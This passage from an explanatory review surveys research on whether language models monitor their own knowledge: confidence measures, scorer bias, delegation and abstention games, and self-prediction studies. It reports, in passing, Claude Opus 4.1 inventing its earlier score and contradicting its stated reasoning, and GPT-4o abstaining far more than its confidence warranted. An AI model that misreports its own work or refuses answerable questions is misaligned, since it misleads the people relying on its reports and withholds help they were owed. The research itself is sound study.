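"What is the capital of Canada?" has no pair of options, so there is no *d*′ to divide by. A tester can force the calculation by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the confidence rating as the response. But then *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio stays close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used the M-ratio in this way in the paper's first version. He later withdrew those results and replaced the measure with one from information theory, normalised metacognitive information:

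*I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness).

The denominator is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before we see its rating. If a share *p* of the answers is right, this entropy equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The numerator is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the rating reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the ratings are useless and 1 if they reveal exactly which answers are right.

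For the person in the trivia example, the entropy of whether an answer is right is 0.88 bits. It is 0.65 bits for high-confidence answers and 1 bit for low-confidence answers, half of which are wrong. The weighted average is 0.79 bits, so the ratings reduce the uncertainty by 0.09 bits, or about 10%. The model starts with only 0.47 bits because its answers are usually right, and its ratings reduce that by 0.009 bits, or about 2%.

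Even useless ratings seem to carry a little information in a finite sample. If we shuffled the model's 100 ratings at random among its answers, the measure would still average about 0.014, so most of the 0.02 is probably noise. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the ratings 2,000 times and subtracting the average shuffled value from the original one.

Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how many answers are right but does not compare the ratings with what the model's ability makes possible, so an easier task can still raise the score. Mutual information also ignores whether confidence is higher for right or wrong answers. A model that was reliably more confident when wrong would score well, and a tester would notice only by also looking at the AUROC.

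### A biased scorer

Cacioli still had difficulties after changing the measure. He asked four small open-weight models 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven temperature settings, which gave 224,000 answers, and used the models' token probabilities as the confidence signal. The second version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00.

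The fault was in the program that marked the answers. It looked for close matches with a list of accepted answers, so it often marked a correct answer wrong when a model gave it inside a longer sentence. Human judges checked 1,200 of its decisions and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models write longer answers.

In the third version, dated 30 July 2026, the program also accepts a right answer inside a longer sentence. Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, but its normalised information fell from 0.33 to 0.21, which moved it from first place to third. One possible reason is that its longer answers had lower token probabilities and had also been more likely to be marked wrong, so the probabilities appeared to predict errors when they partly predicted length.

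The correlation between accuracy and information weakened to −0.80 on the main set of questions and disappeared on the other set. With only four models, −0.80 is weak evidence, because random rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, a third of the time. Even the corrected program still rejects some correct answers. Human judges found that 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this share varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

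Some findings still held. The most informative model on the main set had about twice the normalised information of the least informative one, and all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology. The differences also affected how much accuracy improved when Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest token probabilities. Accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama 3, but only from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2.

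Anyone who scores open-ended answers by computer should check a sample of each model's answers by hand, because an overall error rate can hide this kind of bias. The risk is greater when people take the same test, since a person is likely to type "Ottawa" where a model writes a full sentence.

The M-ratio can be very unstable when *d*′ is small. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, written before these corrections, Cacioli (2026) ran one Llama 3 model on the same 3,000 open-ended questions with its internal numbers stored at two levels of precision. The M-ratio for questions on the arts went from 0.61, the worst of four subjects, to 1.54, the best, while the AUROCs ranked the subjects in the same order both times. All the *d*′ values were below 0.9, so modest shifts in the denominator produced large swings in the ratio. The M-ratio also had no clear meaning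 for open-ended questions.

### Which signal counts as the model's confidence

A tester can get a confidence value from a stated number, from token probabilities or from agreement across repeated answers.

Token probabilities have to be combined if the answer is longer than one token. The usual method is to average their logarithms,

(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token),

where *L* is the number of tokens. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. This gives a continuous signal without asking the model anything, but not every company releases the probabilities. The signal also mixes the content of an answer with its wording. A model that is certain of "Ottawa" may still divide its probability between "Ottawa" and "The capital is Ottawa". Cacioli accordingly describes it as a measure of fluency and not a pure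 metacognitive signal.

Agreement between replies works as a confidence signal for any model, but measuring it across 20 replies, as the *MetaFaith* study did, takes about 20 times as much compute as generating one. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same, and a higher temperature will usually reduce agreement even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

The choice of confidence measure affects which claims a result can support. The tester calculates token probabilities and agreement from outside, so neither requires the model to evaluate its answer. If either predicts correctness well, as Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities often do, this shows only that the answers a model favours tend to be right. Cacioli would count such a signal as monitoring, but it would not meet the stricter definitions discussed earlier.

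For a test of metacognitive prompts, the stated number matters most because it is what the prompt asks for. A tester can record all three signals for the same answers and check whether the stated number helps to predict correctness once the other two are known. If it doesn't, it may only restate a first-order signal. If it does, the extra information must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from an evaluation of the answer or from surface features of the question.

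*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of its cases. The model's stated confidence had a high AUROC of 0.88 and still predicted correctness after the adjustment, which makes it less likely that the model was only recognising hard cases. Missing information lowered the confidence ratings by about 5 points, but conflicting information had no significant effect, though it should have. Presenting the options by name, which changed only the format, lowered the ratings by about 3 points.

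### The numbers models prefer

A confidence scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible ratings, but models use few of them. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

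Models keep giving round numbers even when the scale makes them awkward. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, some models gave ratings outside the limits, and 21% of the smaller Qwen model's ratings fell well outside them. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models still gave ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. A person who followed the instructions and treated the endpoints as "no confidence" and "certainty" would have adjusted their ratings to fit the scale.

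The ratings still have some value. The AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so a model that alternates between "90" and "95" may give "95" more often when it is right. But testers shouldn't read much into the five-point difference, and they should look at the distribution of the ratings before computing anything from them.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which all the models had higher M-ratios than on 0 to 100. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They computed *d*′ from the confidence ratings themselves, which Cacioli warns against, so their M-ratios are not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean. Their meta-*d*′ is actually an older measure, type 2 *d*′, which compares how often right and wrong answers exceed a fixed level of confidence. Fleming and Lau reject this measure because the general level of confidence distorts it. A fixed cut-off at 90% also falls at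 a different point on each scale among the numbers a model uses most. Calibration error was also lowest on the 0–20 scale, but calibration is a different property. Comparing AUROCs for the same answers on both scales would be a better test of which one to use.

### When longer reasoning makes confidence less useful

Being better at a task does not necessarily make a model a better judge of its own answers. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 17 models from five series. Reasoning improved with model size, but sensitivity, or how well models separated their right answers from their wrong ones, did not. In some series, the smallest models were more sensitive than the larger ones.

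Sha and colleagues attribute the problem to the reasoning traces. Long traces that varied little from run to run improved the models' answers but made it harder for the models to evaluate those answers. When the researchers trained small models on traces from large ones, the small models' sensitivity fell too. Better performance is unlikely to explain the lower sensitivity, at least on two-choice tasks, where it usually makes sensitivity look higher.

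It is less clear why a trace should have this effect. When a model rates its answer, its input may already contain pages of argument for that answer and little against it. This would fit the rebus puzzles described earlier, where models more often kept a wrong answer when they could see the reasoning that had led to it. Long reasoning may also push nearly all the ratings to the top of the scale, as with the model in the trivia example, leaving too few different values to separate right answers from wrong ones.

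A reflection prompt that makes a model write more could improve its answers while making its confidence less informative. A tester who records only accuracy would call the prompt a success. To measure the prompt's effect on monitoring, the tester also has to collect confidence ratings in every arm of the experiment, using the same scale and wording, and compare the sensitivity of those ratings across arms.

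## Testing monitoring through choices, without asking for a report

Animals can't tell an experimenter how sure they are, so psychologists who study animal metacognition let them choose whether to take or skip a test. If an animal mostly skips the tests it would have failed, its choices may reflect an evaluation of its own knowledge. The method also suits language models, which readily report how sure they are, because those reports may be mere imitation. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested them with choices, which are harder to copy from human writing.

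### Opting out

In a 1995 experiment, a dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the tone it had just heard and get an easy one instead. The dolphin seldom skipped the lowest tones, which it judged well, but skipped more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz and its accuracy fell.

The psychologist Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), describes three ways the dolphin could have done this without monitoring itself. Tones close to 2,100 hertz had often gone unrewarded, so it may have learned to press the third paddle for those tones, just as it had learned to press the other paddles for other tones. It may have used its own hesitation as a cue, since animals tend to waver when they don't know how to respond. Or the responses may have competed, so that the dolphin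 pressed the third paddle whenever the tone gave it little reason to press either of the others.

Hampton's own experiment from 2001 makes all three explanations much less likely. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and had to pick it out after a delay. At the end of the delay, before the test pictures appeared, a monkey could accept or decline the test. A monkey that accepted got a favourite reward if it chose correctly, while one that declined always got a less attractive reward. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

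The forced trials show how accurate the monkey is when it cannot decline the test. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses between two options. It will pass 80% of the forced tests. If it declines 40% of the optional tests at random, it will still pass 80% of those it accepts, but if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will pass every test it accepts. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on the forced tests. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when Hampton had shown them no picture.

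The table shows how to rule out each of the simpler explanations, in animals and as nearly as possible in language models.

| Explanation without monitoring | Control in animals | Nearest control in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Certain items have seldom paid off | Use new items and untrained conditions | Adjust for topic, length and apparent difficulty |
| Hesitation predicts failure | Offer the choice before the test appears | Allow no written reasoning before the choice |
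| Skipping wins when no answer has a strong pull | Separate the choice from the test | Ask for the choice alone, then show the question again |

Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation for his monkeys' choices, but they might instead have used their posture or general arousal to tell whether they had been paying attention. Hampton (2019) still holds that some animal metacognition appears to rest on introspection. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2025) also finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories, although most experiments still present the skip option and the test at the same time.

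### The first-order reply

Peter Carruthers has long argued that first-order states of varying strength can explain this behaviour, and in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* he applies the argument to memory tests. A person could follow a rule such as "take the test if there was a red bird on the screen, otherwise decline". If an image of the bird comes to mind, she takes the test. The rule is about the screen, so she can follow it without thinking about her memory, even though she might say that she took the test whenever she could recall the picture.

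Carruthers and Williams (2019) propose in *Comparative Metacognition* that animals in tasks like the dolphin's weigh risks. An animal that finds two stimuli hard to tell apart imagines each response, expects it to fail, and prefers to skip. They cite a finding that capuchin monkeys at first used the skip option poorly in a task where a guess succeeded half the time. The capuchins began to skip appropriately when a harder version with six options cut the chance of a lucky guess to below 20%. This fits the risk account, but an animal that monitored its uncertainty would also have more reason to skip when a guess was less likely to succeed.

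Their other evidence is a study by Nicholson and colleagues, who gave adults with and without autism an opt-out task modelled on the animal experiments and asked them for explicit confidence judgments about similar material. If both tasks used the same monitoring, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the correlation was almost zero in both groups. Autistic participants did as well as the others at opting out but worse at judging their confidence. Carruthers and Williams admit that people might have a separate kind of metacognition for each task, though they see little reason to think so. Either way, a tester can't assume that a subject who opts out well will also give good confidence reports.

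Of the five claims, Carruthers's reply denies only second-order representation and is compatible with tracking and use in behaviour. If a monkey accepts a test because an image comes to mind, its choice still depends on the state of its memory, which tracks whether it will pass. The dolphin's choices are weaker evidence because they might depend only on the tone.

### Answering or delegating

Ackerman turned the opt-out task into a Delegate Game for language models. For each question, a model could answer or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to maximise the number of questions the team got right. The prompt began with 50 earlier questions and showed which ones the teammate had got right, so that the model could estimate the teammate's ability. Ackerman had already asked the model every question in a baseline test, without the option to delegate.

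He tested 17 models released since early 2024, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately. The models included GPT-5 in its non-thinking mode and Claude Opus 4.1. The four question sets covered hard science problems and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

A model could do well by delegating whatever looked hard. Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between the model's choices and its baseline accuracy, adjusting for the subject, the type of answer, experts' difficulty ratings where available, and the question's length and share of non-alphabetic characters. Where he had access to token probabilities, he also adjusted for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

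Many of the models still answered more often when they had been right at baseline, but the partial correlation never exceeded about 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better, with a statistically significant trend on three of the sets.

The correlation is also lower for models that are reluctant to delegate, so a value of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean poor monitoring. Suppose a model would get half the questions wrong and delegates one in ten, always one it would have got wrong. Its correlation is only 0.33, even though every delegation is correct. Several models had such a bias. OpenAI's were usually too willing to answer, and GPT-5 was the most extreme, which may explain its weak score.

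Ackerman also used a more sensitive measure, the entropy of the model's answer at baseline, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely over the options. This measure doesn't penalise a model for being confidently wrong. On the multiple-choice sets, the partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the models had an internal signal related to these probabilities and could act on it.

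Response competition is a possible objection, as it was with the dolphin. A model with no strong candidate for an answer may output the symbol for "delegate" only because nothing else is more probable. In a stricter version, Ackerman asked some of the more successful models only whether they wanted to answer, and showed them the question again if they did. The effect shrank but mostly remained. Unlike Hampton's monkeys, which had to choose before they saw the test, the models could still read the question when they chose, and may have begun to compute an answer.

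Apparent difficulty often predicted the models' choices at least as well as their own uncertainty did. Almost 30% of the significant cues were associated with choices in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better teammate would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

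The game still has an advantage over asking. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were that they could answer each question, their ratings usually depended more on surface cues and less on entropy than their choices did. Their explanations were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented its score on the earlier questions, reporting 22% in one reply and 64% in another, and some of its decisions contradicted the reasoning it had just written.

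### Choosing again

While the Delegate Game tests whether a model can tell that it knows an answer, Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether it can tell what its answer would be. The model sees a question from the baseline test and a message that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The prompt hides that answer and tells the model to choose a different one. To do so reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

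Models often change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman needed a baseline for this too. In a neutral version, the message said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score is

(change rate when told it was wrong − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 15% of its answers after the neutral message and 40% after the other message, it scores 0.25 / 0.85, or about 0.29. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

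A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies in multiple-choice questions. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had previously got wrong, one that picked implausible options would not favour its original second choice, and one that made noisier choices would spread its probability more widely over the options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had higher change rates that none of these strategies could explain on both question sets.

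Ackerman concludes that these models can model themselves to some extent, though apparently not in the way people do. A person who could reconstruct her earlier answer would avoid it and repeat it only if she was unsure what she had said, so uncertainty should make her change her answer less reliably. The models instead changed their answers more often when they were uncertain, as measured by how widely their baseline probabilities were spread. Ackerman also expected people to judge what they know better for facts than for reasoning problems, but the models showed no such difference. He tested no human participants, so both contrasts rest on introspection about what people seem to do.

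The pattern of changes also suggests a simpler explanation. Being told "your answer was incorrect" may merely lower the probability of the model's top option. The model would then change its answer more often when uncertain, because its top options would be close in probability, and it would usually move to its second choice, as these models did. This resembles the self-simulation that Singh and colleagues distinguish from introspection, since the model only starts to answer the question and moves away from the result. A useful control would tell the model that someone else's hidden answer was wrong. If the model avoided its own first choice just as often, the game would be measuring a reaction to the word "incorrect" more than self-modeling.

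### From confidence to abstention

A Delegate Game shows that a model's choices correlate with its uncertainty, but not that uncertainty causes them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to establish the causal link with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. None of these models wrote a long reasoning trace, so the results may not carry over to models that do.

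GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions about obscure facts and got 63.7% right. The researchers took its confidence from the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted when. The fitted curve was roughly

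P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.87 × (*C* − 0.77))),

where *C* is confidence. At 50% confidence GPT-4o abstained about 79% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search of Wikipedia found related text.

Confidence was the best predictor of abstention, but GPT-4o made poor use of it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%, even though its confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the separate set of questions. Answering only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident could have raised that accuracy to about 94%, assuming its confidence in right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width. The prompt may be partly to blame because it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, so GPT-4o may often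 have been judging the options rather than its own knowledge.

To get causal evidence, the researchers changed Gemma 3's activations while it chose, adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguished high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones. Gemma abstained on 7% to 66.5% of the questions, depending on the direction and strength of the change, compared with 28.2% without any change. But the researchers had defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly represent an inclination to answer, and adding that inclination would reduce abstention even if the pattern carried no evaluation of the answer.

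Kumaran and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering. Since Gemma picked its most probable option, this shift is almost the same as abstaining less. The experiment shows that this internal state controls the choice, but it is less clear that the state is confidence in the ordinary sense.

The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on the confidence it had shown before it was given a threshold, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The other models weighed confidence against the threshold differently, and Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the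 instructions.

Stated confidence gave the most interesting result for the second-order claim. In a separate step, each model saw its own first answer and rated how likely that answer was to be right. These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did, but in all four models, adding them to token probabilities predicted abstention better than token probabilities alone. Abstention therefore depended on more than the strength of the favoured answer. Kumaran and colleagues say this fits a second-order account but does not establish it. The extra information could also come from a first-order signal that token probabilities capture imperfectly.

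Evidence from longer tasks is less encouraging. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) concludes from MIRROR, a test of sixteen models from eight laboratories, that models may have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is monitoring without control.

### When one mistake costs more

A subject can also respond to risk without skipping anything, by demanding more evidence before giving the answer that would be costly if wrong. Servajean and Servajean tested this with the two-choice tasks described in the previous section, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Some prompts described one of the two answers as risky, and others mentioned no risk. The measure was the decision criterion,

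*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)),

which is zero if the subject favours neither answer. If we count "positive" responses, a higher *c* means that the subject needs stronger evidence to call a review positive.

GPT-5's criterion moved in the right direction in all three tasks. It was always above 0.6 when one answer was risky and below −0.6 when the other was. A subject with a *d*′ of 2 and a criterion of 0.6 would call 66% of positive reviews and 5% of negative reviews positive. With a criterion of −0.6, it would call 95% and 34% of them positive, respectively. DeepSeek and Mistral also shifted in most cases, though some of their shifts were small or not statistically significant.

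If the models had avoided the word "positive" by switching some of those answers to "negative" at random, their *d*′ would have fallen. For example, if a subject with a *d*′ of 2 and a criterion of zero did this until it called only 66% of positive reviews positive, its *d*′ would fall to about 1.6. But Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in *d*′ in 23 of 27 comparisons between prompts. This suggests that the models mostly changed their answers to borderline cases, which requires some graded sense of how strong the evidence is.

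But that sense can be entirely first-order. An email filter gives each message a spam score, and its owner can raise the score at which it deletes a message. The filter then deletes fewer legitimate messages without evaluating its own decisions. Likewise, a language model told that a wrong "positive" would be disastrous can require a more positive review before giving that answer. This is the kind of risk-based choice that Carruthers and Williams attribute to monkeys. The shift is evidence that the models respond sensibly to a stated risk, and adding an option to abstain, as Servajean and Servajean suggest, would bring the test closer to measuring monitoring.

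### Running a choice test

The following procedure suits both people and models. It makes apparent difficulty uninformative, so the tester doesn't have to adjust for it afterwards.

1. **Control what the subject knows.** Write short texts about 200 invented people, and include the birthplaces of a random half. Human participants study the texts, and the model gets further training on them. The questions about birthplaces then all look equally hard, as in Hampton's trials with no picture to remember.
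2. **Set the payoffs.** A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *w* points and declining earns nothing. A subject with a probability *p* of being right should answer if *p* is greater than *w* / (1 + *w*). That is 50% if a mistake costs 1 point and 75% if it costs 3.
3. **Ask for the choice by itself.** The subject accepts or declines each question without writing out any reasoning or rating its confidence. Only the question is in view, not the study texts.
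4. **Collect every answer later.** People answer all the questions, including the ones they declined, after making all their choices. A model answers them in new conversations, several times each, so that one lucky guess counts for little.
5. **Compare choices with the subject's own accuracy.** Do this separately for each payoff, and check whether the accepted questions are the ones the subject later gets right.

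Suppose a subject later gets 100 of the 200 questions right. When a mistake loses 1 point, it accepts 100 questions, gets 80 right and scores 60. When a mistake loses 3 points, it accepts only 60, gets 54 right and scores 36. A subject that responds only to the stated risk might also cut back from 100 questions to 60, but it would pick them without regard to what it knows, so it would get about 30 right and 30 wrong and score about −60.

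## Checking whether a self-report uses inside information

A model can rate its answers well, or decline the right questions, by a method that would work just as well for an outside observer. A test for privileged access therefore needs such an observer. The model and the observer each predict or describe the same thing about the model, using the same text, and the tester compares their accuracy.

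Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions and rates its confidence in each answer. A second model reads the questions and answers and rates how likely each answer is to be right. If both sets of ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, the comparison gives no evidence that the first model used inside information. If the second model's ratings do better, the first may still have inside information, because a stronger model may know the answers itself. The tester should therefore also check whether the two sets together predict correctness better than the second model's ratings alone. If they do, the first model picked up something the second missed, though it could still be a cue in the text.

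### Choosing the outsider

The easiest outsider to set up is another model that reads the same text without any special training. It works well for testing whether the text reveals the state, but it has no information about the subject's habits. If the subject nearly always says "cat" when asked to name an animal, it may have learned this about itself in training, and it will then outperform an outsider that has never seen its answers.

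To remove that advantage, the tester can train the outsider on examples of the subject's behaviour. The result then depends on how alike the two models are. Two models that agree on 90% of questions can predict each other with 90% accuracy just by answering for themselves. A subject that predicts itself with 90% accuracy therefore seems to have no advantage over such an outsider, but a large one over a very different model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore controlled for the similarity between the two models' internal predictions. An outsider may also predict less accurately because it is worse at the task in general, so it helps to have each model predict the other.

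The tester can also train a simple classifier on the words of the input instead of using a second language model. The classifier has no access to the subject's internal states and hardly any understanding of the text. If it does as well as the subject, the task does not require inside information, although the subject may have used some anyway. If it does worse, the subject's advantage may come only from understanding the text better.

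### Predicting one's own answers

Much of the later work follows a design from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They asked a model to suppose it had received a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and to name the second character of the answer it would give. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They then ran the original prompt in a separate conversation to see what the model actually wrote. They asked for a property of the answer because a model could produce the answer itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". They also didn't allow the model to reason in writing.

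Before fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The test compared each model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of another model trained on the same number of examples of that behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more training data didn't close the gap. The older GPT-3.5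 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

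Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use self-simulation, in which a model starts to compute its answer and then reports that answer's second letter. This would explain why the models failed at questions about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compute a whole story before writing its first word. If the models do use self-simulation, the result would show privileged access but not introspection in the strong sense that Singh and colleagues use.

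An outsider can also easily beat a model's self-simulation by running the model itself. Anyone who runs Llama on the original prompt will learn the second letter almost every time, using about as much computing as asking Llama to predict it. Song and colleagues cite the *Looking Inward* result as evidence of privileged access, but if a third party may run the model, the result seems to fail their own test, which requires a self-report to beat any outsider with the same computing budget.

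Llama's advantage in predicting its own behavior disappeared on the question closest to a reflection prompt. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, both well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Later comparisons disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Each model became much better at judging such claims about itself, but the other model judged them just as well after training on the same claims. The improvement therefore came from the examples, and the study found no evidence of privileged access.

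*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for self-explanation with a different method. A model explained one of its answers, and a second model used the explanation to predict the first model's answers to other questions. Models' own explanations helped more with these predictions than explanations by other models, even when those models were stronger. Some of the advantage may come from the model having seen its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one by default, also had it.

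An explanation can be informative in this way without any self-examination. A model that believes tomatoes are vegetables will probably say so when explaining an answer about them, and the same belief will shape its next answer. If another model believes they are fruit, its explanation will be less useful for predicting the first model's answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from the self-prediction results that models are better at modelling themselves than others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, and that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

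### Describing trained-in preferences

Predicting an answer is different from knowing what produced it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested the latter by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers and gave each its own kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. The options in each choice differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker preferred the option with the higher score,

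score = Σ (weight × attribute value).

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without giving them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the models' weights. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked.

In separate conversations, each model imagined making a choice as Macbeth and reported how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights the models were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The same models without the training served as the outsiders, and their reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore doesn't explain the accuracy, and the models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they couldn't see any.

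After the models trained on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, their accuracy on the other half improved further, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The experiment does not show how the models produced these reports, and Plunkett and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences without inspecting the process behind a choice. For example, "Macbeth likes low ceilings" is a fact about a character, and a model could recall it like any other fact.

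A second model trained on Macbeth's choices would be of little help here, because it would acquire Macbeth's weights too and could presumably report them just as well. Singh and colleagues point out that the access is privileged only compared with that of an observer who sees a single conversation. An observer who can ask for many choices can estimate the weights from them, as the researchers did.

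Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This suggests that the models learned something general about reporting weights. But these preferences were not random, so an outsider with common sense might guess many of them, and the training may have taught the models to turn a sensible guess into five numbers. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses, before and after the same training, would show how much of the gain came from inside information.

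### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues also retested Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model that judges its own temperature from a sentence it has written. They had four GPT and Gemini models write about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence.

The reported temperature depended on the style of the sentence. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a crazy sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about a fictional creature.

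In a second study, Song and colleagues compared each model's reports about itself with guesses by a fresh copy of the same model and by the other three models. The guessers saw the request and the sentence. The self-reports were no more accurate than the other models' guesses. Neither beat chance, so the study shows more about how little the sentences revealed than about who has better access.

A model is also unlikely to have privileged access to its temperature setting. The software applies the setting after the model has computed its token probabilities, so the activations don't directly encode it. The model could only infer it, for example from words it had given a low probability. That cue would be partly private, because another model would have given those words different probabilities. Apparently the models didn't use this cue, or one short sentence didn't contain enough of it. The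 result is good evidence against trusting these temperature reports, but we can infer little from it about states that the activations do contain.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

Neurofeedback avoids this problem by starting from the activations. In the human version, someone afraid of spiders might look at pictures of them while a scanner records her brain activity. A computer turns the activity into a score, which she tries to lower using whatever mental strategy works. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*.

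They used short descriptions of moral and immoral actions. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer into a single list of numbers, *h*, and measured how far it lay along a chosen direction, *w*:

*a* = *w* · *h*.

Sentences with *a* above the median got the label 1, and the rest got 0. One direction came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to distinguish moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most across sentences.

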